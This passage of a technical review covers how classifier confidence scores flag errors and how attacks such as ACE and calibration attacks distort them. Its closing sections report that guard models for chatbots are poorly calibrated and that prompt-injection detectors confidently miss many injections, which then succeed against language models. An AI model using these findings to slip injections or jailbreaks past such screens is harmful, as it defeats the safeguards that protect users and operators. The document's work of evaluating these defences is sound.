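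Zhu and colleagues warn that such methods may fail when few or no training errors remain. Corbière and colleagues had already looked for a way round this by training ConfidNet on images that the classifier had not seen. They held out 10% of the data for the purpose, and the precision-recall area usually fell:

| Data and network | Trained on the classifier's training images | Trained on held-out images | Top-class probability |
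|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, one hidden layer | 57.34% | 33.41% | 37.70% |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 43.94% | 34.22% | 35.05% |
| House numbers | 50.72% | 47.96% | 48.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.94% | 48.93% | 45.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.68% | 73.85% | 71.99% |
| Road scenes | 50.28% | 50.15% | 48.53% |

In the first three rows, ConfidNet trained on held-out images did worse than the top-class probability, which needs no second network. The held-out sets were small and the classifiers accurate, so the classifiers made few errors on them too. CIFAR-100 was the exception, with a classifier that was 95.56% accurate on training images but 65.96% accurate on held-out ones. If it trained on 45,000 images, it misclassified about 2,000 of them, compared with about 1,700 of the 5,000 held-out images, so the two versions of ConfidNet had similar numbers of errors to learn from.

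A second network trained to predict p_y can also learn from differences among correct predictions, because a training image with a p_y of 0.6 gives it a different target from one with 0.99. Corbière and colleagues think this detail helps when errors are scarce. When they trained the second network only to distinguish right from wrong, its area under the precision-recall curve on CIFAR-10 fell from 49.94% to 47.95%. But if the classifier fits its training set so closely that p_y is almost 1 for every image, this detail disappears as well.

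### Changing the classifier as well

Tsiligkaridis (2020), in *Failure Prediction by Confidence Estimation of Uncertainty-Aware Dirichlet Networks*, changed both the classifier and the second network that estimates its confidence. The classifier outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of class probabilities, and training penalises it for gathering evidence for wrong classes. For most errors, this pushes p_y, the probability given to the true class, below 1/K, where K is the number of classes. Any prediction with p_y below 1/K must be wrong. The second network still predicts p_y, but training adds a penalty when its estimate is above a threshold near 1/K for an error, or below a slightly higher threshold for a correct prediction.

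Each cell below gives the precision-recall area for errors, then the AUROC:

| Data | Ordinary, top-class | Ordinary, predicted p_y | Dirichlet, top-class | Dirichlet, predicted p_y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion items | 47.09 / 91.85 | 46.36 / 91.94 | 61.59 / 92.01 | 63.80 / 93.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.99 / 89.22 | 71.55 / 92.92 | 61.45 / 90.54 | 74.31 / 93.79 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 groups | 62.62 / 86.78 | 69.36 / 88.71 | 67.48 / 86.48 | 73.15 / 88.13 |
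| Tiny ImageNet | 83.47 / 84.90 | 85.85 / 87.06 | 83.85 / 82.97 | 87.30 / 86.96 |

The two columns for the ordinary classifier are an independent test of ConfidNet's idea of predicting p_y. Predicting it made almost no difference on fashion items but raised the AUROC by 1.9 to 3.7 points on the other three datasets, more than Corbière and colleagues had found. Tsiligkaridis's classifiers were fairly small, so they may have made more training errors for the confidence predictor to learn from.

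The advantage of the Dirichlet classifier is less certain. Its precision-recall areas are higher throughout, but its AUROC is slightly lower than the ordinary classifier's on the last two data sets. A classifier that makes more errors would produce the same pattern without ranking its errors any better. The results table does not give the accuracies, which would show whether this happened.

Tsiligkaridis also included a setting that can give errors more weight in training to make up for how few there are. He left it at 1 in all the experiments, which weights each error the same as each correct prediction, so any benefit came from the penalties and the new classifier.

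### Calibration does not sort errors

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration does not guarantee that operators can use confidence to flag likely errors. A network that is 94% accurate and reports 94% confidence for every image is perfectly calibrated, but its errors have the same confidence as its correct predictions.

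Zhu and colleagues tested ten methods meant to improve calibration or to detect inputs from unknown classes. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors on known classes with ResNet-110, averaged over three training runs:

| Method | What it does | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | Ordinary training | 90.13% | 84.91% |
| Mixup | Trains on blends of two images | 86.21% | 84.60% |
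| Label smoothing | Trains towards less than full probability for the true class | 81.41% | 82.40% |
| Focal loss | Gives less weight to easy images in training | 90.66% | 84.63% |
| Energy score | Replaces softmax with the logarithm of the sum of exponentials of the logits | 84.72% | 76.80% |

Focal loss was slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 by this measure. The top-class probability with ordinary training had the best excess area under the risk-coverage curve for all three networks on both data sets, though sometimes by a small margin. Zhu and colleagues found the same general pattern on ImageNet.

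Methods such as label smoothing reduce overconfidence by lowering confidence on all predictions, including correct ones. This brings average confidence into line with accuracy but narrows the gap in confidence between correct and incorrect predictions. Methods for detecting unknown classes are designed to find inputs far from the training data, whereas many ordinary errors are confusions between two familiar classes.

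Temperature scaling, the simplest calibration method, usually makes little difference to how well confidence scores flag errors. It is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of those scores only when there are two classes, although Corbière and colleagues write that it does not affect the ranking. At a temperature of 2, the top-class probability becomes 0.47 for output A above and 0.42 for output B, which reverses their order. In Zhu and colleagues' test on ResNet-110 and CIFAR-10, the best possible temperature raised the AUROC from 90.76% to 90.88%, but one chosen on separate validation images lowered it to 89.15%.

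*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) cites the FD-Shifts benchmark (Jaeger et al., 2023) as confirming that no score computed from the logits alone consistently beats the top-class probability.

### Choosing which inputs to label first

A company may collect millions of unlabelled inputs and have the budget to label only a few thousand. Feng and colleagues proposed labelling the inputs with the highest Gini scores first. In one of their tests, on handwritten digits, the method reached an APFD of 0.984 in under half a second. The rival methods, most of which looked for inputs that activate unusual parts of the network, reached at most 0.658.

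Feng and colleagues mentioned entropy as an almost equivalent alternative but did not test it. Weiss and Tonella repeated the study and added the missing comparisons. They tested 39 methods on four tasks and trained 100 networks for each task, so that chance differences in training would not determine the result.

They also replaced the adversarial examples in the original tests with corruptions such as blur, noise and typing errors. Attacks that stop just past the decision boundary leave the top-class probability low, which makes the errors easy to find with any softmax score. DeepGini scored 0.991 on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial digits, but only 0.878 on a mixture of ordinary and corrupted ones.

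Each cell gives the APFD in per cent on the ordinary test set, then on the set with corrupted inputs added:

| Score | Digits | Fashion items | CIFAR-10 | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini score | 98.22 / 87.80 | 86.35 / 72.36 | 70.89 / 68.90 | 73.52 / 68.93 |
| Top-class probability | 98.22 / 88.09 | 86.42 / 72.26 | 70.81 / 68.79 | 73.52 / 68.93 |
| Top-two gap | 98.21 / 88.61 | 86.28 / 71.80 | 70.55 / 68.47 | 73.52 / 68.93 |
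| Entropy | 98.20 / 87.27 | 86.03 / 72.47 | 70.97 / 69.03 | 73.52 / 68.93 |
| Surprise adequacy | 92.48 / 69.73 | 76.71 / 71.48 | 61.17 / 57.93 | 66.20 / 65.18 |

Weiss and Tonella found no significant differences between the Gini score and the simple softmax scores. DeepGini succeeded because it used the softmax output, and its particular formula hardly mattered.

Surprise adequacy measures how unusual a network's activations for an input are compared with those for the training examples. The version in the table uses the activations in a hidden layer. It divides the distance from the input to the nearest training example of the predicted class by the distance from that example to the nearest one of any other class. Earlier studies grouped these values into ranges and counted how many ranges a test set covered. Weiss and Tonella found that using the values directly often worked better, but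 all versions still generally did worse than the softmax scores. The version in the table also took more than 17 minutes to sort the digits, compared with one or two seconds for a softmax score.

Surprise adequacy was more useful for choosing new training data. On corrupted film reviews, retraining on the inputs it selected raised accuracy by 0.48 percentage points more than retraining on random ones, compared with 0.37 for the Gini score. Across the tasks, though, its results did not differ significantly from the simple softmax scores' results, and the gains were small for every method.

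Corbière and colleagues found a similar weakness in Trust Score, another ratio of distances to training examples. On one network trained on handwritten digits, Trust Score had an area under the precision-recall curve of 52.18%, against 37.70% for the top-class probability, but it did worse than the top-class probability on house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A good result for a distance-based score on handwritten digits is therefore weak evidence that it will work on harder images.

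### Testing whether the prediction survives a change

No softmax score flags an error that the classifier makes with high confidence. Adversarial distance, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, might flag such errors, and it can be measured without the true label.

Suppose a two-class network makes two predictions, each with a logit gap of 6 and therefore a top-class probability of 0.998. The gap's gradient with respect to the input has length 2 for the first prediction and 30 for the second. Dividing the gap by this length gives estimated distances to the decision boundary of 3 and 0.2. A much smaller input change could therefore reverse the second prediction, although the softmax output is the same for both.

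Adversarial distance improves on the softmax scores only if errors tend to be closer to the boundary than correct predictions with the same logit gap. An error deep inside the wrong class's region would have a large distance, so it would not be flagged. Searching for the smallest perturbation is also slow.

Perturbation consistency is a test that requires less computation. It applies a few mild changes to the input and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, used six changes: a two-degree rotation, slightly higher brightness, slightly higher contrast, faint noise, light blur and JPEG compression. Label stability is the share of changes that don't change the predicted class. The consistency score is the average of label stability and one minus the mean change in top-class probability.

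The table gives the average AUROC for detecting errors on unaltered test images, over 201 runs:

| Networks | Runs | Top-class probability | Consistency score | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, only the last layer trained on the task | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Transformers, only the last layer trained on the task | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
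| Thirteen mixed models | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Ensembles of last layers | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

The consistency score took 8 to 15 times as long to compute and was less accurate in every group. It didn't help find confident errors either. Among predictions with a top-class probability of at least 0.90, label stability had an AUROC of 0.508, about the same as guessing, compared with 0.773 for the gap between the two leading logits. There were only about 15 errors per run in this range, so these figures are less certain than the ones in the table.

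Kalita and Singh give a convincing explanation for the result. For a prediction to flip, the leading logit must fall, a rival's must rise, or both, until the gap between them has closed. Let Δ be the list of changes in all the logits. Two of its entries can close the gap by at most √2 times its Euclidean length, so a flip requires

logit gap ≤ √2‖Δ‖.

For example, if a change lowers the leading logit by 0.5 and raises the runner-up by 0.5, its Euclidean length in logit space is about 0.71, and it can close a gap of at most 1 between the two. The original output already contains this gap, so consistency can add information only if errors and correct predictions with the same original logits respond differently to the changes.

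To test this, Kalita and Singh divided the images in each of 84 runs into ten groups with similar logit gaps. Within the groups, the size of the logit changes predicted errors only slightly better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.515. This also weakens the case for adversarial distance, but not conclusively, because an attack searches for the most harmful direction and the six perturbations used here do not.

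The operators can also use the inequality to find predictions that mild changes are unlikely to flip. For each of 1,000 unlabelled images, they measure the largest value of √2‖Δ‖ over the six changes, then set a threshold that only about 5% of these values exceed. If a new image comes from the same source, the chance that its logit gap exceeds the threshold and one of the changes still flips its prediction is at most about 5%. On average, 23.2% of images had gaps above the threshold, and 98.9% of their predictions were correct, compared with 82.6% for the rest. The method ranks images exactly as the logit gap does, so it adds a principled threshold but does not improve the ranking. The share of images above the threshold ranged from 1.2% for the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for the transformers on STL-10, another set of everyday pictures.

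A stable prediction can still be wrong. On scans of the retina, one network was right only 62.9% of the time, but 91.3% of mild changes to the scans left its predictions the same. This was partly because the four diagnoses were equally common in the test set but not in the training data. Only 8% of training scans showed drusen, small deposits under the retina, and the network recognised 12% of the drusen cases in the test set. Its predictions for the drusen cases it missed were as stable as those for the other scans.

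Consistency did help when noise had made the network overconfident. On CIFAR-10 pictures with four kinds of added noise, the consistency score's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the logit gap's. Checking only whether blur changed the output worked even better, with an AUROC of 0.878 against 0.753, probably because blurring removes some of the noise that caused the error. It also helped against attacks that had made the network confident in a wrong answer.

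The gain under noise is hard to use in practice. Kalita and Singh fitted a simple model that combines consistency with confidence. Its AUROC rose by 0.13 when they fitted it to labelled examples of the same noise, but by only 0.009 when they fitted it to clean images and 0.002 when they fitted it to every type of corruption except noise. All these noise results come from CIFAR-10.

The softmax probabilities can also be averaged over several altered copies of the input. With horizontal flips and two-pixel shifts, the averaged top-class probability scored 0.939 on the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, against 0.920 for the ordinary top-class probability. In the group of thirteen mixed models, also on CIFAR-10, both scored 0.865. Averaging is therefore worth trying, but the evidence comes from one data set, and the benefit depends on the network.

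### Looking for confident errors in the features

Shin and Kim looked for information that the top-class probability discards. The image transformer ViT-B/16 converts each image into 768 features before computing its logits. At any point in this 768-dimensional space, the top-class probability changes in only one direction, and a very small movement in any of the other 767 leaves it unchanged. This shows that the features contain other information, but not that this information helps to find errors.

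Their method, CANARY, adds a measure of distance to the top-class probability. It uses no further training of the classifier:

1. Take the features of all correctly classified training images and find the 512 directions in which they vary most.
2. Remove those directions from every feature vector, because Shin and Kim expect them to repeat what the softmax output already shows.
3. For a new image, measure the distance in the remaining directions to its 100th nearest neighbour among training images of the predicted class.
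4. Convert this distance and the top-class probability into percentiles, using correctly classified validation images.
5. Add the logarithms of the two percentiles, with a weight chosen on ordinary validation images.

Shin and Kim tested CANARY on altered and unfamiliar pictures in 385 combinations of network and type of shift. It did at least as well as the top-class probability in 382 combinations by excess risk-coverage area and in 379 by AUROC. The largest loss of AUROC was 0.0002. CANARY therefore rarely did worse in these tests, although the 385 results come from only five networks and are not independent.

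The gains were largest where the top-class probability ranked errors poorly. Two differently trained versions of ViT-B/16 gained 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points, and the larger gain went to the version with the less reliable softmax scores. Kalita and Singh found a similar pattern across 19 types of corruption, where consistency helped more as overconfidence increased. But CANARY's single weight carried over from ordinary images to unfamiliar ones, while their fitted combination mostly did not. CANARY has only one number to fit, which reduces the risk of overfitting.

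A distance score that works well alone can add almost nothing when combined with the top-class probability. Shin and Kim measured distance only to training images of the predicted class instead of to all training images, which raised the AUROC of the distance score alone by 5.6 percentage points. When they combined the distance score with the top-class probability, the advantage over using all training images shrank to about 0.2 points, because both scores reflected how well the image fitted its predicted class.

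The choice of distance mattered more on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong. Distance to the predicted class still improved error detection for every network. Distance to all training images helped less, and for ViT-B/16 it made the combined score worse than the top-class probability alone. This result comes from one network on one data set, but operators who added that distance there would have missed more errors.

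## When inputs are chosen to distort the confidence score

The top-class probability helps operators find errors on ordinary test images because errors there tend to score lower than correct predictions. Softmax does not guarantee this, and a wrong class can have any probability up to 1.

An attacker can therefore keep searching after the prediction has changed. In the opening example, the network classified the altered cat picture as a dog with probability 0.51. If a stronger perturbation moves the logits for cat, dog and truck to 0.5, 4.0 and 0, the probability of "dog" rises to 0.95. An operator who checks every prediction below 0.6 would catch the first altered picture but accept the second, whose score is higher than the original picture's 0.67.

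An attacker can also change the confidence without changing the prediction. With logits of 1.05, 1.0 and 0, the network still predicts "cat", but with a probability of only 0.43. Accuracy stays the same, so a developer who monitors only accuracy would not notice the attack.

### Ranking errors above correct predictions

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, combined both directions in an attack they call ACE, short for Attack on Confidence Estimation. It works on one image at a time:

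1. Compute the gradient of the predicted class's softmax probability with respect to the input.
2. If the prediction is correct, move every pixel value by ε in the direction that lowers this probability. If it is wrong, move every value in the direction that raises it.
3. If the predicted class has changed, halve ε and try again, up to 15 times. If no size works, leave the image as it was.

The table shows the area under the risk-coverage curve for five ImageNet networks, with the top-class probability as the confidence score. A lower area is better. Ordering the inputs at random would on average give an area equal to the network's error rate, shown in the last column.

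| Network | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.05 | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.070 | 0.142 | 0.437 | 0.457 | 0.240 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.069 | 0.079 | 0.185 | 0.301 | 0.223 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.090 | 0.104 | 0.237 | 0.318 | 0.282 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.067 | 0.081 | 0.210 | 0.360 | 0.229 |
| VGG16 | 0.081 | 0.094 | 0.208 | 0.298 | 0.265 |

Accuracy was identical in every column. At ε = 0.05, an operator choosing which predictions to check would have done better picking at random than using the confidence scores, for all five networks. At 0.005, this was true only of ResNet-50. The attacker could see each network's predicted class but not its gradients, and computed the perturbations on ten other ResNet-50 networks. ResNet-50 was probably affected most because it shares their architecture.

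A change of 0.005 is slightly more than one of the 255 brightness steps in an image file, and well below the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. The smallest change, 0.0005, is about an eighth of a step, so saving the picture as an ordinary file would normally erase it.

The attack nearly reversed the confidence ranking when it had access to the network's gradients. At ε = 0.005, almost all of EfficientNet-B0's 20% most confident predictions were wrong. The network misclassifies only 22% of images in total, so this group contained nearly all its errors.

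More elaborate scores also failed. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked SelectiveNet, which trains a separate output to decide which predictions to accept. On CIFAR-10, a version that accepted 78% of its predictions got 0.67% of those wrong. Attacking the selector raised that error rate to 7.72%, and attacking the softmax probability raised it to 8.29%. Both exceed the network's 6.46% error rate on all images. Averaging five ResNet-50 networks helped somewhat, but the area still rose from 0.064 to 0.279 at ε = 0.005. Galil and El-Yaniv report that ordinary adversarial training gave no significant protection.

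The attacker's main practical obstacle is that ACE requires the true label of every image, which determines whether to raise or lower the confidence. Another accurate classifier could supply most of these labels.

### Expected calibration error

The risk-coverage curve depends only on the order of the scores. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether their values are right. The tester sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions:

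ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Here is a small example with 100 predictions:

| Confidence range | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 18 (60%) | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 70 | 0.95 | 63 (90%) | 0.05 | 0.035 |

The ECE is 0.065. The upper bin contributes little, although it contains seven errors with an average confidence of around 0.95.

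A few attacked inputs can have little effect on this average. Suppose a network gives 990 ordinary images a confidence of 0.99 and classifies 99% of them correctly. An attacker then adds ten images that the network misclassifies with the same confidence. The accuracy of the bin falls to 98%, so the ECE rises from 0 to only 0.01, although it is 0.99 on the ten attacked images alone.

Perfect calibration on ordinary data doesn't limit how confidently a network can misclassify altered inputs, because calibration describes averages over images from a particular source. A network could be perfectly calibrated on a set of photographs and still assign a probability of 0.99 to a wrong class on an altered copy of every photograph.

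### Four calibration attacks

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, measured how far an attacker can raise the ECE without changing any predicted class. They tested four attacks:

- The underconfidence attack shrinks the gap between the two largest probabilities.
- The overconfidence attack raises the top-class probability towards 1.
- The maximum miscalibration attack makes correct predictions underconfident and errors overconfident, as ACE does.
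- The random confidence attack picks a target between 1/K and 1 for each image and moves the confidence towards it.

The attacks on the confidence score are adapted from Square Attack and PGD. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT) under the adapted Square Attack, with perturbations measured in the maximum norm. Caltech-101 is a set of pictures of everyday objects.

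| Network and data | Accuracy | Before | Underconfidence | Overconfidence | Maximum | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 | 0.606 | 0.558 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 96.6% | 0.035 | 0.361 | 0.028 | 0.397 | 0.344 |
| ResNet-50, traffic signs | 97.2% | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.029 | 0.419 | 0.399 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | 0.064 | 0.572 | 0.043 | 0.616 | 0.549 |
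| ViT, Caltech-101 | 96.1% | 0.137 | 0.426 | 0.081 | 0.415 | 0.364 |
| ViT, traffic signs | 94.7% | 0.040 | 0.459 | 0.029 | 0.519 | 0.454 |

The overconfidence attack lowered the ECE in four of the six rows. These networks are nearly always right, so pushing confidence towards 1 brings average confidence closer to the accuracy. The attack also removes the low scores that would have marked the errors. For ResNet-50 on Caltech-101, average confidence rose to 99.2%, and a tester who looked only at the ECE would have recorded an improvement.

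The maximum miscalibration attack has a theoretical maximum ECE of 1 − q/K, where q is the accuracy and K is the number of classes. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 that maximum is 0.99, but the attack reached 0.606. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the gap to the limited number of steps. Their stopping rule probably contributes too, because the search for lower confidence ends once the two largest probabilities are within 0.01 of each other, and the top class may then still have almost half of the total probability.

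The attack needed fewer tries to lower confidence than to raise it. For ResNet-50 predictions on CIFAR-100 that started near 90%, it took 8.5 tries on average to subtract ten percentage points and 36.5 to add ten. At least part of the difference comes from softmax, because raising confidence required a larger change in the log-odds of the predicted class. Lowering confidence to an average of 77.9% corresponds to a shift of about 0.9 in the log-odds, while raising it to an average of 99.0% corresponds to a shift of about 2.4.

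Adversarial-image detectors were less reliable against these attacks. On CIFAR-100, one detector separated images altered by the ordinary Square Attack from clean ones with an AUROC of 100%, but its AUROC was only 70.5% for the underconfidence version. On traffic signs, the same detector still reached 99.0% against maximum miscalibration with PGD, so detection depends on the data and the attack.

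### Repairing the calibration

Obadinma and colleagues ran the maximum miscalibration attack against a range of defences. The table shows the results on CIFAR-100:

| Defence | ResNet-50 accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | ViT accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 | 93.8% | 0.014 | 0.568 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 | 88.6% | 0.066 | 0.519 |
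| Training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 | 92.2% | 0.026 | 0.537 |
| AAA, an adjustment of the outputs | 88.0% | 0.038 | 0.225 | 93.8% | 0.106 | 0.200 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 | 93.8% | 0.044 | 0.137 |

Temperature scaling gave excellent calibration on ordinary images but almost no protection under attack. Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed for these attacks, did best. It maps low confidence scores into a narrower, higher range, on the assumption that most predictions are correct and that the attack has mostly lowered their scores.

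That success is less useful than it looks, because neither of the two calibration measures in the comparison shows whether the defended scores can still separate errors from correct predictions. A system that reported 100% confidence for every input would have an ECE of 0.12 on this ResNet-50 and 0.06 on this ViT, lower than any defence in the table. No attack could change its scores, but they would be useless for finding errors. Compression scaling raises low scores without lowering the scores of confident errors, and if it preserves the order of the scores, it cannot repair the ranking that the attack damaged.

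Obadinma and colleagues also tried a certificate, based on randomized smoothing, that gives a lower bound on a smoothed classifier's expected confidence. The bounds for attacked and unaltered images did not differ significantly, but smoothing lowered the classifier's accuracy.

### Robust error at a fixed rejection threshold

A developer could try to lower the network's confidence on all attacked inputs instead of keeping it well calibrated on them. Obadinma and colleagues report that Stutz and colleagues proposed this in 2020, changing adversarial training so that attacked images receive low-confidence predictions, which the operator can then filter out. Such a network may have poor robust accuracy in the usual sense, because attacks still change its predictions, but the defence works if the filter removes the wrong ones.

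To measure this, a tester first fixes a rejection threshold on unaltered images, for example at the level that accepts 99% of correct predictions. An attack succeeds only if it produces a wrong prediction above the threshold. Suppose an attack causes errors on 600 of 1,000 images, but only 50 of those errors score above the threshold. The robust error is 60% without rejection and 5% with it. Fixing the threshold in advance matters because a classifier that rejected everything would have no errors.

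An attack that stops just past the decision boundary leaves the top-class probability low, so a threshold of 0.9 rejects every result. To pass a threshold τ, the wrong class must lead every other class by at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)) in logits, which is 2.2 for a threshold of 0.9 and 4.6 for 0.99. If the perturbation can change this lead by 10 per unit of distance, the attacker needs to move only another 0.22 or 0.46 beyond the boundary. Carlini and Wagner's parameter κ sets the required lead, so a fair test would use it or maximise the probability of a wrong class directly.

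Obadinma and colleagues did not include Stutz and colleagues' method among the defences they attacked, so their results do not show whether it withstands these attacks. They also trained models on calibration attacks, which lowered the ECE under attack only from 0.606 to 0.504 on ResNet-50, but this training had a different aim from Stutz and colleagues' method.

Thresholded robust error also does not count correct predictions that the operator rejects because of an underconfidence attack. On CIFAR-100, such an attack cut ResNet-50's average confidence from 91.6% to 46.5%. With an average that low, a threshold of 0.9 would reject at least 48% of images, even though the network still classifies 88% of all images correctly. A tester should therefore also report the share of correct predictions that an attack can push below the threshold.

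### Guard models for language models

Companies that run chatbots often screen prompts and replies with a guard model, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. Most guard models are language models that answer with a label such as "safe". To get a confidence score, researchers apply softmax to the logits of the two labels and ignore all other words.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) covered nine guard models and 12 benchmarks in an early study of calibration, *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% for replies, from MD-Judge. Several models gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%. Two corrections that take little compute helped. Temperature scaling worked better for replies. For prompts, the researchers favoured contextual calibration, which corrects a model's built-in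 bias towards one label and needs no labelled validation data.

Liu and colleagues also tested WildGuard on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a chatbot's safety rules. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 92.8%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 34.9%. They take this as a warning about reliability under attack. If "unsafe" is the class that F1 counts, most of this calibration error was underconfidence. An F1 score of 92.8% would then mean that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong. Overconfidence cannot add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts, so at least 21 of the 34.9 points must come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied. The ECE alone does not show whether a guard model is overconfident or underconfident.

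The figures also depend on the test procedure. WildGuard's ECE on OpenAI's moderation benchmark was 33.8% in this study and 20.6% in a 2026 comparison described below.

### Confidently missed prompt injections

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in text that a language model reads, such as an email or a web page, to divert the model from its task. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three published detectors that give each input a probability of being an attack: ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. For each detector, Biswas chose the threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in one benchmark, then kept it for all the others. The table gives the share of attacks missed:

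| Type of attack | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | Prompt-Guard-2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injections typed directly as prompts | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Harmful content hidden in documents | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Instructions in documents that divert the task | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |

In every case with at least ten misses, the missed attacks had an average attack probability of 0.01 or less. This is partly due to the choice of threshold, because a detector misses an attack only when it scores the attack below the threshold, and the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028. Biswas acknowledges this and reports that most averages were below the threshold by a factor of two to thirty.

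The larger Prompt-Guard-2 had an ECE of 0.062 on the documents with harmful content, which would pass many audits. On the attacks alone, Biswas's version of the measure was 0.907. The test set had 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so attacks made up about 7% of it and accounted for roughly all of the 0.062 (7% of 0.907). In general, m confidently missed attacks among N inputs can add at most m/N to the ordinary ECE, however dangerous they are.

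The figure of 0.907 is one minus the average attack probability, because every input in the attack-only calculation is an attack. It is not a calibration error in the usual sense. A detector that gave every document a score of 0.072, the true share of attacks, would be perfectly calibrated on the whole set, yet its attack-only figure would be 0.928. The figure also does not mean that the detector missed 91% of the attacks, since it missed only 13 of 60. It does show how much the detector relied on its very low threshold. Because the average attack probability was 0.093, at most 19% of the attacks can have scored 0.5 or more, so an operator who used the conventional threshold of 0.5 would have missed at least 81%.

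Many of the missed injections succeeded when Biswas ran them against two language models with no other protection. Of the injections that succeeded against the larger model, ProtectAI-v2 had missed 64%, and the two Prompt-Guard-2 models had missed 60% and 97%.

Human review of doubtful inputs would probably recover few of these misses because their scores look like confident safe verdicts, though Biswas argues this without testing it. Changing the threshold doesn't help much either. When Biswas reset it using harmless documents from the same source, again allowing 1% false alarms, the three detectors missed 96% to 100% of the instructions that diverted the task. Their scores hardly separated attacks from harmless documents, with AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.63. A general-purpose language model judging the same inputs had an AUROC of 0.91 but still missed 80.5% of the attacks at its original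 threshold. A better threshold could help this model because its scores separated attacks from harmless documents well.

These injections came from fixed benchmarks, and nobody had selected them to fool these particular detectors. All the document attacks came from one benchmark, so the miss rates may differ for other documents.

### Overconfident error rate

Counting confident errors is a simpler way to keep them visible. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) defines the overconfident error rate as the share of all examples that a model misclassifies with confidence above 90%. If a guard model makes 80 errors in 1,000 verdicts and 30 of those errors have confidence above 90%, the rate is 3%. Unlike in an ECE bin, correct verdicts cannot cancel out these errors.

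Their comparison of 13 guard models on seven benchmarks shows why an extra measure is useful:

| Guard model | ECE | Mean squared error of the probability | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| NemoGuard | 0.126 | 0.104 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.33 |

Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard have almost the same ECE, but Llama Guard 4's cross-entropy is more than three times as high. A wrong verdict has a cross-entropy loss of 2.3 at 90% confidence and 9.2 at 99.99%. Since the squared errors are similar, most of the difference must come from a minority of wrong verdicts with extremely high confidence. The overconfident error rate would count an error at 91% and one at 99.99% equally, so cross-entropy adds information about how confident the wrong verdicts are.

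Lek and colleagues' own model, LLaDA-Guard, compares how well the text fits the labels "safe" and "unsafe". They report that it combines a low ECE with few overconfident errors. It had the lowest average on all three measures in the table, but its lead over Llama Guard 3 in ECE was small. The benchmarks were separate from its training data, but no attacker had chosen their inputs to distort its scores.

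A developer can also lower the overconfident error rate without correcting any verdicts. With two labels, a temperature of 2 lowers a confidence of 95% to 81%, so an error at 95% no longer counts as overconfident. The rate is informative only alongside the share of correct verdicts with confidence above 90%, which the same change would also reduce.

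## Summarising a whole model in one number

Testing a network produces one value per image. To rank networks on a leaderboard, testers combine these values into a single number, usually by averaging them. How informative the average is depends on what they measured for each image.

### Equal averages with different error rates

Suppose three ten-class networks have the following correct-class probabilities (p_y) under attack. On network C's errors, a single wrong class holds the other 0.51.

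| Network | p_y under attack | Mean p_y | Error rate | Mean cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 on every image | 0.60 | 0% | 0.51 |
| B | 0.99 on 60% of images, 0.015 on 40% | 0.60 | 40% | 1.69 |
| C | 0.99 on 22% of images, 0.49 on 78% | 0.60 | 78% | 0.56 |

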